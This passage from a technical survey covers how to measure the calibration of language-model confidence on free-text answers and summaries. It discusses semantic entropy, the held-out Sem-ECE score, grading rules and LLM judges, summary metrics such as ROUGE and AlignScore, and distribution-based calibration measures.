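Semantic entropy is about 0.33 for the first model in the table above and 1.21 for the second. Its AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Much of the signal comes from grouping the answers by meaning. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong, and this count alone had an AUROC of 0.79.

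An entropy of 0.33 isn't a probability of being correct, so it can't go straight into the ECE formula. The simplest way to get a number between 0 and 1 is to use the share of samples in the largest group. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 samples per question and proposed an explanation of when this share should be calibrated.

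Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose that a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right on only 60% of such questions. It could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from *every* wording of that meaning. Training to predict text should already have found such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left, but they have only partial evidence that training makes these improvements.

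The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It predicts nothing of the kind for models trained on human preferences or rewards, or for models that reason first and therefore don't know in advance where they will end up. More than 650 experiments on trivia, factual and mathematical questions mostly agreed:

- Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and it made no difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence.
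- Tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration held up after supervised fine-tuning and became significantly worse after training on preferences.
- Base models that reasoned first on mathematical problems were *under*confident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had a modest share of the samples.

This share also depends on the sampling temperature, the same adjustment as the $T$ described earlier, applied to each token as the model writes. A low temperature makes the responses more alike, which raises the measured confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5.

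### Sem-ECE and the winner's curse

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, turn this idea into a procedure for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. They call it Sem-ECE, and it works like this for each question:

1. Ask the model the question many times and collect the responses.
2. Have an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's output) group the responses by meaning.
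3. Take the most frequent group as the model's answer.
4. Use that group's share of the responses as the confidence score.
5. Grade the answer against the reference, and compute ECE over all the questions in the usual way.

Using the same responses for steps 3 and 4 introduces a hidden bias. The most frequent group wins partly because the model favours it and partly by luck, which inflates its share. Auction theorists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group in ten samples has an average share of 0.62, even though each answer has a probability of 0.50.

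The remedy is to split the responses, choosing the answer with one part and measuring its share in the other. Suppose that a model answers the Everest question with 1953 60% of the time and 1952 40% of the time, in various wordings, and that ten samples come out like this:

| Used to choose the answer | Held out |
|---|---|
| "1953" | "1952" |
| "It was in 1953" | "In 1953" |
| "29 May 1953" | "It was 1952" |
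| "1952" | "1953" |
| "1953, by Hillary and Tenzing" | "The year was 1952" |

The first five samples choose 1953, with a share of 4/5. Its share of the held-out five is only 2/5. A single split of ten samples is obviously very noisy, so the averages over many repetitions are more informative:

| Confidence score | In this example | Average over many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five samples that chose the answer | 0.80 | 0.70 |
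| Share of all ten, if all ten choose the answer | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Share of the five held-out samples | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| True probability of the favourite answer, 1953 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same-sample scores are too high on average, as expected. The held-out score is too low, because about 32% of the time the most frequent answer in five samples is 1952, which is not the model's true favourite, and the held-out score then correctly reflects that the model gives this answer only 40% of the time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues call this a selection bias, but it is a bias only if the target is the probability of the model's true favourite. The held-out share is right on average for the chosen answer, which is the one a user would see.

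Both biases disappear as the number of samples grows. They are tiny when one answer is far ahead, but they matter when the top two are close.

A lower ECE from held-out samples doesn't prove that the estimate is more accurate, since almost any reduction in an overconfident model's scores would lower ECE. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that when the gap between the top two answers is moderately small, the held-out version gives a smaller ECE that is further from the value that unlimited samples would give. The held-out ECE is both smaller and closer to that value only for questions with the smallest gaps.

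### Five commercial models on three benchmarks

For their experiments, Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and averaged the held-out score over ten random splits into halves. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (expert-level questions in many fields) and PopQA (questions about often obscure people and things). The table gives the ECE for stated confidence and for the held-out share:

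| | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, held-out | HLE, stated | HLE, held-out | PopQA, stated | PopQA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

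The held-out share had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in the other three: Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and, by a very small margin, Mistral on PopQA.

With 50 samples, holding some out reduced ECE by only 0.006 to 0.02 compared with the same-sample score, and left it between 0.17 and 0.67. Almost all of the error therefore comes from models repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude's average same-sample confidence was 0.835 and its accuracy was 0.482. The difference of 0.353 equals its ECE, so it was overconfident at more or less every confidence level.

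The comparison with stated confidence is less reliable. When a response contained no readable confidence, Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted it as 100%, which makes a model that ignores the instruction to state its confidence look overconfident. They also averaged the stated numbers over all 50 responses, including those whose answer differed from the chosen one. Claude's PopQA results cover 499 questions, against about 2,000 for each of the other models, so its row isn't strictly comparable with theirs. The table also doesn't include AUROC, so it can't be used to judge which score is better at picking out wrong answers.

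### Long answers to scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) judge agreement much more favourably in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They tested up to 20 open models on seven datasets, mostly of science and mathematics questions.

In an experiment that looked only at letter probabilities, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto a single letter in most model families, whether or not that letter was correct. Reasoning models differed by developer, with gpt-oss and Magistral showing the same collapse, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning compared several options, kept more spread-out probabilities. Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence because recalibration can't repair it.

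The other experiment compared four confidence scores on the same 685,000 long responses from 12 tuned or reasoning models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

| Confidence score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few high values dominated, with no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. |
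| P(True) | Many models gave scores near 1 regardless of whether they were right. |
| Product of token confidences, adjusted for tokens with similar meanings | Scores fell to almost zero for every long response. |
| Agreement among ten responses | Higher agreement went with higher accuracy across models and datasets. |

The product's failure is unsurprising, because even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, a response of 2,403 tokens would score about $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

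The success of agreement should be interpreted more carefully, because Müller and colleagues measure it differently. Their main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be a perfect 1 even if confidence were always 20 points too high. They also report ECEs and reliability diagrams, which they interpret as showing good calibration.

They also score every response, not only the most common answer, by how many of the others agree with it. For multiple-choice questions, they ask the model about each option separately, so responses agree when they give the same verdict on that option. If seven responses mark an option correct and three mark it incorrect, their formula gives the seven 6/9 each and the three 2/9 each. (Elsewhere they describe scores in tenths, which would count each response as agreeing with itself.) Whenever the majority is right,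 the minority responses are wrong and have low scores, which helps calibration, but a user who is shown only the majority answer doesn't see those responses.

This may explain part of the disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning disrupted calibration on math problems. A score can rise steadily with accuracy and still be much too low.

How well agreement is calibrated probably also depends on the questions. Slips in a long calculation tend to produce different wrong numbers, so errors lower the agreement. But a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for a minor politician can repeat the same error 50 times. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors would undermine their method, but they see no sign of a systematic problem on their tasks, though there clearly was one on SimpleQA and HLE. It would be unwise to assume that agreement is calibrated on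 factual questions because it works on arithmetic.

### When disagreement is not an error

Agreement can also be too low. Suppose a model is asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If it knows both, it might say "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Every response is correct, but the largest group has a share of about 0.5. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ valid answers, each gets $1/N$, so the model looks less confident the more answers it knows.

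Adding up the shares of all the valid answers would solve this, but that requires knowing which answers are valid, which the confidence score was supposed to help predict.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one version had a single correct answer, another had several, and the third left out something essential, so the right response was to ask what the user meant. They tested 16 confidence scores on five models using the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which measures how much average quality improves as the least confident responses are dropped. PRR is 1 if the confidence score ranks responses perfectly by quality and 0 if the ranking is random.

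| Average PRR | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores got worse in both harder settings. Stated confidence worsened most on questions with several valid answers, which is odd, since it could in principle reflect that any of them is acceptable. The average hides a large difference between models, as stated confidence stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B.

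Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification and often settled on the same interpretation each time, so their responses agreed and looked confident. Goloburda and colleagues grade all such responses as wrong, which is strict, but a user who meant something else would probably also consider them wrong.

PRR measures discrimination, so these figures don't show how much calibration changed. The mechanism still affects calibration directly, because correct responses get lower confidence when a question has several valid answers, and consistently misreading a question that the model should have queried raises the confidence of its response.

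The problem of several valid answers is most severe for summaries. Ten good summaries of the article on Himalayan climbing could each select different facts, and a judge with a strict standard for shared meaning would put each in its own group. The largest group would then have a share of 0.1, however good the summaries were. A lenient judge that checked only whether they described the same events might put all ten in one group and give them a confidence of 1.0, including the one that dates the first ascent to 1952.

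## What counts as correct when the model writes its own answer?

To measure calibration on free-text answers, researchers need a correctness label to compare with each confidence score. For open-ended questions, they use several grading rules that can give different results for the same answer. For summaries, they must first decide what counts as correct. These choices can change the measured calibration even when the answers and confidence scores stay the same.

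### Five ways to grade a short answer

Suppose that a question asks for the year of the first ascent of Everest, and that the only reference answer is "1953". Five grading rules are common:

- *Exact match* requires the answer to be identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
- *Containment* requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer.
- *Token F1* measures word overlap. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer) as $2PR/(P+R)$.
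- An *LLM judge without a reference* decides from its own knowledge whether the answer is correct.
- *Answer matching* gives a language model the question, the answer and the reference, and asks whether the two mean the same.

| | "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit in 1953" | "1952, not 1953" | "In the early 1950s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
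| Judge without a reference | 1 | 0, if it knows the year | Probably 1 |
| Answer matching | 1 | 0 | 0, if the rules are strict |

The first answer is right, but its grade is 0, 0.25 or 1, depending on the rule. Not counting "the", it has seven words, and only one of them is in the reference, so its precision is 1/7 and its F1 is 0.25. The wrong answer "1952, not 1953" has twice the F1 because it is shorter.

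The answer "in the early 1950s" is true but vague, so graders need a convention for scoring it. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs its human graders to mark an underspecified answer wrong, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20", and to accept extra detail unless it is false. A more lenient convention would raise the measured accuracy, and a model that looked overconfident might then look calibrated. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses a continuous score instead, with classes that run from contradictory to equivalent, but anyone who needs a 0-or-1 label still has to choose a cutoff.

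Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often such rules go wrong. Their annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers that five systems, GPT-4 among them, had given to trivia and search-engine questions. The table shows how much credit each rule withheld from correct answers and how much it gave to wrong ones, on average:

| Grading rule | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
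|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Containment | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Answer matching (yes or no) | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects about four out of five correct ones, probably because chat systems tend to answer in sentences. Answer matching is the best of the four methods, but it still rejects a fifth of the correct answers, which is surprising given how well it has done in other tests.

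### How closely answer matching agrees with people

Chandak and colleagues ran the best-known of those tests. They measured agreement with *Scott's π*, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the two graders use each label overall. The correction matters when most answers are right. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its π is about −0.05.

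The first test used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A program can check these answers by rule, which provides the ground truth.

| How the model's success was assessed | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
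| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, matching against the reference | 0.98 |

Without the reference answer, DeepSeek V3 was a much worse grader than the small matcher, even though it has 671 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many. A judge without a reference more or less has to solve the problem itself, while a matcher only has to compare two answers.

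The 0.26 for multiple choice, which was not caused by misread letters, means that picking the right option is weak evidence that the model can produce the answer unaided. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked correct on the multiple-choice version but wrote a wrong answer without the options.

For questions that a program can't grade, two people assessed 800 responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Chandak and colleagues kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both people considered specific enough to have a single answer. On these, DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors of the strongest ones were false accepts. (The choice between multiple choice and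 answer matching also changed the ranking of models.)

The selection of questions limits this result. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so they were filtered out. This removed more than half of the set and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues say that their findings don't apply to questions with several correct answers, or to summaries.

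*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports similar agreement on 400 short answers from five datasets, measured with Cohen's κ, which also corrects for chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the reference answers, had a κ of 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other. The two annotators had a κ of 0.95 with each other.

Language models match responses to an answer key well, and most of the remaining error comes from the key. In the two human-graded studies, people compared each response with the *reference*, so they measured whether a language model applies the key as a person would. Feng and colleagues asked whether the answer was true, so their finding that matching rejected 20% of correct answers doesn't contradict these studies. They estimate that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's own labels counted as wrong were in fact correct, often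 because the reference list was incomplete or out of date. Only about 4% of the answers that the labels counted as right were wrong.

Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against Wikipedia passages retrieved using only the question. This cut the credit withheld from correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08, but raised the credit given to wrong answers from 0.03 to 0.07 and cost about four times as much. Plain matching was still more accurate on answers that the dataset's labels counted as right. Plain matching is probably the better choice for a benchmark with a carefully maintained key.

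### Grading errors that look like miscalibration

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $m$ the share of correct answers that the grader rejects (the miss rate) and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-accept rate). The measured accuracy is then, on average,

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

With $a = 0.80$, $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$, this is $0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73$. A perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.80 would therefore look 7 points overconfident. If the same model were also perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice test, where comparing letters causes no grading errors, its calibration would appear to differ by 7 points between the two formats solely because of the grading errors on its written answers.

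Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the direction of the bias depends on the accuracy. Measured accuracy is too high when the true accuracy is below $f/(m+f)$ and too low when it is above. With the error rates above, the turning point is 1/3. If the grader is equally unreliable at every level of confidence, the same formula applies to each bin of a perfectly calibrated model:

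| Confidence, equal to true accuracy | Measured accuracy | The model looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.135 | Underconfident by 3.5 points |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | Overconfident by 2.5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | Overconfident by 7 points |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | Overconfident by 9 points |

On a reliability diagram, these points lie on a line flatter than the diagonal. Real miscalibration often has the same shape, with too much confidence at the high end of the confidence range and too little at the low end, so a reader couldn't tell from the diagram alone that the grader was at fault.

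A lenient grader can hide overconfidence. For example, if a judge without a reference answer rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 35% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 has a measured accuracy of 0.73. If the model's average confidence is also 0.73, it looks calibrated although it is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for $a$ recovers the true accuracy:

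$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

In the first example, this gives $(0.73 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.80$. The correction can be large. For the judge in Lee and colleagues' illustration ($m = 0.1$, $f = 0.3$), a measured accuracy of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero.

Estimating $m$ and $f$ requires answers that both people and the judge have graded. Correcting a reliability diagram requires enough of these answers to show whether the error rates change with confidence. They easily could, because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the judge too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models without checking that it fits each of them. The same caution should apply to tasks, because a judge's error rates on trivia are a poor guide to its error rates on summaries.

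Bad labels also distort recalibration, because the fitted function learns to predict the grader's verdict. Feng and colleagues showed this with two models that answered questions and stated their confidence. They used exact-match labels to fit recalibration functions and to pick the one with the best Brier score for each model and dataset. They then tested the chosen functions on 141 new answers, of which people judged 115 correct. Exact match marked 48 of those 115 as wrong, and marked none of the 26 that people judged wrong as correct.

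By the exact-match labels, the chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 compared with the original stated confidence. By the human labels, they made it *worse* by 0.103. One of the answers shows why. It was correct, the model's stated confidence was 1.00, and recalibration lowered this to 0.72. Exact match labelled the answer 0:

| Label for this answer | Squared error at 1.00 | Squared error at 0.72 | Better confidence |
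|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Human: 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

When the grader rejects a correct answer, it favours whichever rule assigned that answer lower confidence. For a system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 answers, but only about 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the harm was much smaller (0.017) and could have been due to chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Exact match is also an unusually poor grader, and answer matching would presumably cause less harm.

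### What makes a summary good?

Good summaries of the same article can differ in content, and the qualities that readers want can also pull apart:

- *Faithfulness* means that the article supports everything in the summary.
- *Coverage* means that the summary includes the important points.
- *Coherence* means that the sentences fit together.
- *Fluency* means that each sentence reads well.

If a summary of the long article on Himalayan climbing contains only the fact that climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1953, it is faithful and fluent but has almost no coverage. A five-sentence summary might cover every important point fluently but wrongly date the ascent to 1952. Five accurate sentences in random order are faithful but incoherent. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) treats coverage as a kind of recall and faithfulness as a kind of precision,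 and finds that metrics for one don't capture the other. The question "How confident are you in this summary?" is therefore ambiguous, and two sensible graders could label the same summary differently.

**ROUGE** is a family of older metrics that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and uses its length to calculate an F1 score. Suppose that the reference is "Hillary and Tenzing first climbed Everest in 1953":

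| Summary | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Hillary and Tenzing first climbed Everest in 1952" | 7 words | 0.88 |
| "In 1953 two members of a British expedition made the first ascent" | 2 words ("in 1953") | 0.20 |

The summary with the wrong year scores more than four times as high as the accurate one. On real summaries, the results are mixed. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a test of 14 metrics on seven datasets, ROUGE-L agreed moderately well with human judgments of news summaries but failed badly on long documents. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found correlations between ROUGE scores and human ratings of faithfulness ranging from −0.37 to 0.38. According to *References Matter* (2025), metrics of this kind can also rank summarisation systems differently depending on who wrote the reference summary.

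**AlignScore** needs no reference summary, because it compares the summary with the article. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, the method works like this:

1. Split the article into chunks of about 350 tokens, and the summary into sentences.
2. Use a small trained language model to score how well each chunk supports each sentence.
3. Keep the highest score for each sentence.
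4. Average these scores over the summary.

The average can hide a serious error. If four sentences score 0.95 and the one with the wrong year scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.77. AlignScore also measures only faithfulness, so leaving out half of the article does not lower the score.

In **rubric grading**, an LLM judge scores a summary against written criteria, for example from 1 to 5 for each of the four qualities. This can cover all four, but the judge is less reliable here than on short answers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared five LLM judges with crowd workers who ranked summaries from six systems. When asked which of two summaries was better, the judges agreed with the human majority between 71.5% and 84.2% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality, compared with about 50% for guessing.

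Agreement about which summary is better doesn't show that the scores are on the right scale. A judge that always scores one point too low ranks summaries perfectly but fails many that people would pass. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which applied a fixed pass mark to student essays, 56% of all the essays passed on the human reference scores but failed on the scores from the most severe of the cheaper judges. Adjusting that judge's scores with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. Judges can also be too generous when they have no reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which covers general responses rather than summaries specifically, the ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run.

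References help a lot with short answers, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether giving the judge a reference summary helps too. The test used 632 sentences from news summaries in which people had marked the errors, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find those errors. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of erroneous sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it left alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

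| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article undid most of the benefit of the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the easier comparison between two short texts, and then flagged faithful sentences because the reference left them out. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, but the explanation makes sense because a summary can differ from the reference and still be correct, unlike an answer giving the year of an ascent.

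A judge that flags 31% of correct sentences even with access to the article has about three times the 10% miss rate in the earlier example. Longer articles seem to be even harder. On long-document summaries, access to the source raised the judge's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

### Where to draw the line

All of these metrics produce graded quality, but ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, as defined so far, need a label of 0 or 1. The usual solution is to pick a cut-off and count every summary above it as correct. Suppose that five summaries have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that the model has a confidence of 0.7 in each:

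| Cut-off | Summaries that count as correct | Measured accuracy | The model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | Overconfident by 30 points |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 60% | Overconfident by 10 points |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 80% | Underconfident by 10 points |

The summaries and confidence scores are the same in every row, but moving the cutoff for a correct summary by 0.2 makes a badly overconfident model appear mildly underconfident.

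The three results can differ without any arithmetical mistake because each uses a different cut-off for correctness. The probability that a summary scores above 0.75 should be lower than the probability that it scores above 0.55. But a confidence of 0.7 doesn't show which cut-off it refers to. Researchers who ask the model to state its confidence could describe the standard in the prompt, for instance by asking how likely it is that the summary contains no false statement, but token and sampling confidence involve no such prompt. Researchers could also compare confidence with the quality score itself, as *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) does.

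Published cut-offs vary widely, even for short answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.3 for token F1, 0.5 for ROUGE-L and AlignScore, and 0.9 for a metric that compares sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Some papers tried a range from 0.1 to 1.0. When Santilli and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human judgments, the best cut-off for a metric changed with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. A cut-off chosen on one task is therefore unlikely to represent the same standard on another.

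### How the quality metric changes the ranking of confidence scores

The choice of quality metric also affects discrimination. The main evidence for summaries is now rather old. In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 confidence scores against 31 quality metrics, using summaries that GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and an older model, BART, wrote of emails, BBC articles and dialogues. They measured performance with PRR, which needs no cut-off and is 0 for a random ordering.

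The table shows some of the results for Llama 2's email summaries. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Distance from training data measures how much the model's internal representation of a text differs from its representations of the training examples.

| PRR by quality metric | Sequence probability | Token entropy | Distance from training data | P(True) |
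|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| SummaC (checks for unsupported content) | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 rates consistency, given the article | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 rates consistency, given a reference summary | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Average over all 31 metrics | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.13 |

P(True) is the best of these scores with SummaC but the worst with ROUGE-L. Sequence probability is slightly useful when the GPT-3.5 judge gets the article, but worse than random when the same judge gets a reference summary instead. He and colleagues also noticed that when the judge had both, the reference usually influenced its scores more than the article did. Kumar and colleagues measured this directly two years later.

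The reversals are real, but most of the values are close to zero. None of the confidence scores was much good at finding poor summaries, and rankings of nearly useless methods change easily. He and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they doubted whether GPT-3.5 understood what "consistency" meant without a definition. They also had human ratings for 100 dialogue summaries, and here too most confidence scores did little or no better than a random ordering. They give conflicting accounts of whether automatic metrics and human ratings would lead to the same choice of confidence score, describing the rankings as partly similar at one point and as inconsistent at another. The study shows that one quality metric isn't enough, but it doesn't establish which confidence score works best for current models.

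Later tests of the same problem used question answering, where people can check the grades more easily. Santilli and colleagues tried seven grading rules with eight confidence scores, and the ranking of the scores again changed with the grading rule. They traced much of this to answer length. Sequence probability is lower for longer answers, and so is ROUGE-L when the reference is short. A long but correct answer therefore gets both low confidence and a failing grade, so the confidence score appears to have detected an error. Even answer length, used as a confidence score, performed competitively under word-overlap and embedding metrics, but it came last under graders based on language models. Those graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-labelled answers.

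Grading errors that have nothing to do with confidence are less harmful, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the case in which the grader flips each label with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}\,(1 - 2p) + p.$$

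If the grader flips 10% of the labels at random ($p = 0.10$) and half of the answers are right, a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. If 90% of the answers are right, it falls to about 0.65, because half of the answers that the grader marks as wrong are actually correct. Random grading errors alone could therefore make the same model appear worse at spotting its mistakes on an easy task than on a hard one.

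Ielanskyi and colleagues also showed how much researchers can favour a method by choosing the grading rule. The probability of the least likely token ranked among the top three confidence scores 12.5% of the time under an average of several LLM judges, and 50% of the time under the most favourable grading rule. Many earlier results, including Kuhn and colleagues' AUROCs for semantic entropy, depend on word overlap.

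Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and average the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the variation. But as Feng and colleagues point out, averaging can't correct an error that all the judges share, such as rejecting a true answer that is missing from the key. If several judges rely on the same reference summary, they could likewise all reject a faithful sentence that the summary leaves out.

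## How is calibration measured when a summary can be partly right?

Suppose a model states 70% confidence in its five-sentence summary of the article on Himalayan climbing. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that this could mean either a 70% chance that the summary is completely right or certainty that it is 70% right. If one sentence gives the wrong year and the other four are good, the summary fails on the first reading, but on the second its accuracy is close to the stated 70%.

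Ignoring the ambiguity leads to strange results. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, used the ordinary ECE formula, which counted a summary as correct only if it was identical to the reference. Their baseline model had an ECE of 0.0027 on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which looks superb. But a model gives any particular summary a tiny probability and almost never reproduces the reference word for word, so the formula compares one number near zero with another. When they compared individual tokens instead, the same model's ECE was 0.589. (Older summarisation papers also use "calibration" in another sense, as when Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, trained models to give better summaries a higher sequence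 probability.)

There are three main ways to measure calibration when a summary can be partly right. Confidence can be expressed as a distribution over levels of quality, as a forecast of average quality, or as a probability for each claim, if the claims are small enough to be simply right or wrong.

### Confidence as a distribution over quality levels

Huang and colleagues replace the single number with one number per quality level, such as 10% confidence that the summary is poor, 20% that it is fair and 70% that it is good. The model is calibrated if, for every level $s$ and every $q$ between 0 and 1,

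$$\Pr(\text{quality} = s \mid \text{confidence in } s = q) = q.$$

Each level then has its own ECE, and the overall measure, ECE-M, weights these by how often each level occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(\text{quality} = s)\,\mathrm{ECE}(s).$$

In an invented example with 20 summaries and a three-level scale, the model gives one set of confidences to the first ten summaries and another to the last ten.

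| | Poor (0) | Fair (0.5) | Good (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten: confidence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| First ten: actual share | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second ten: confidence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second ten: actual share | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ECE for the level | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share of all 20 summaries | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

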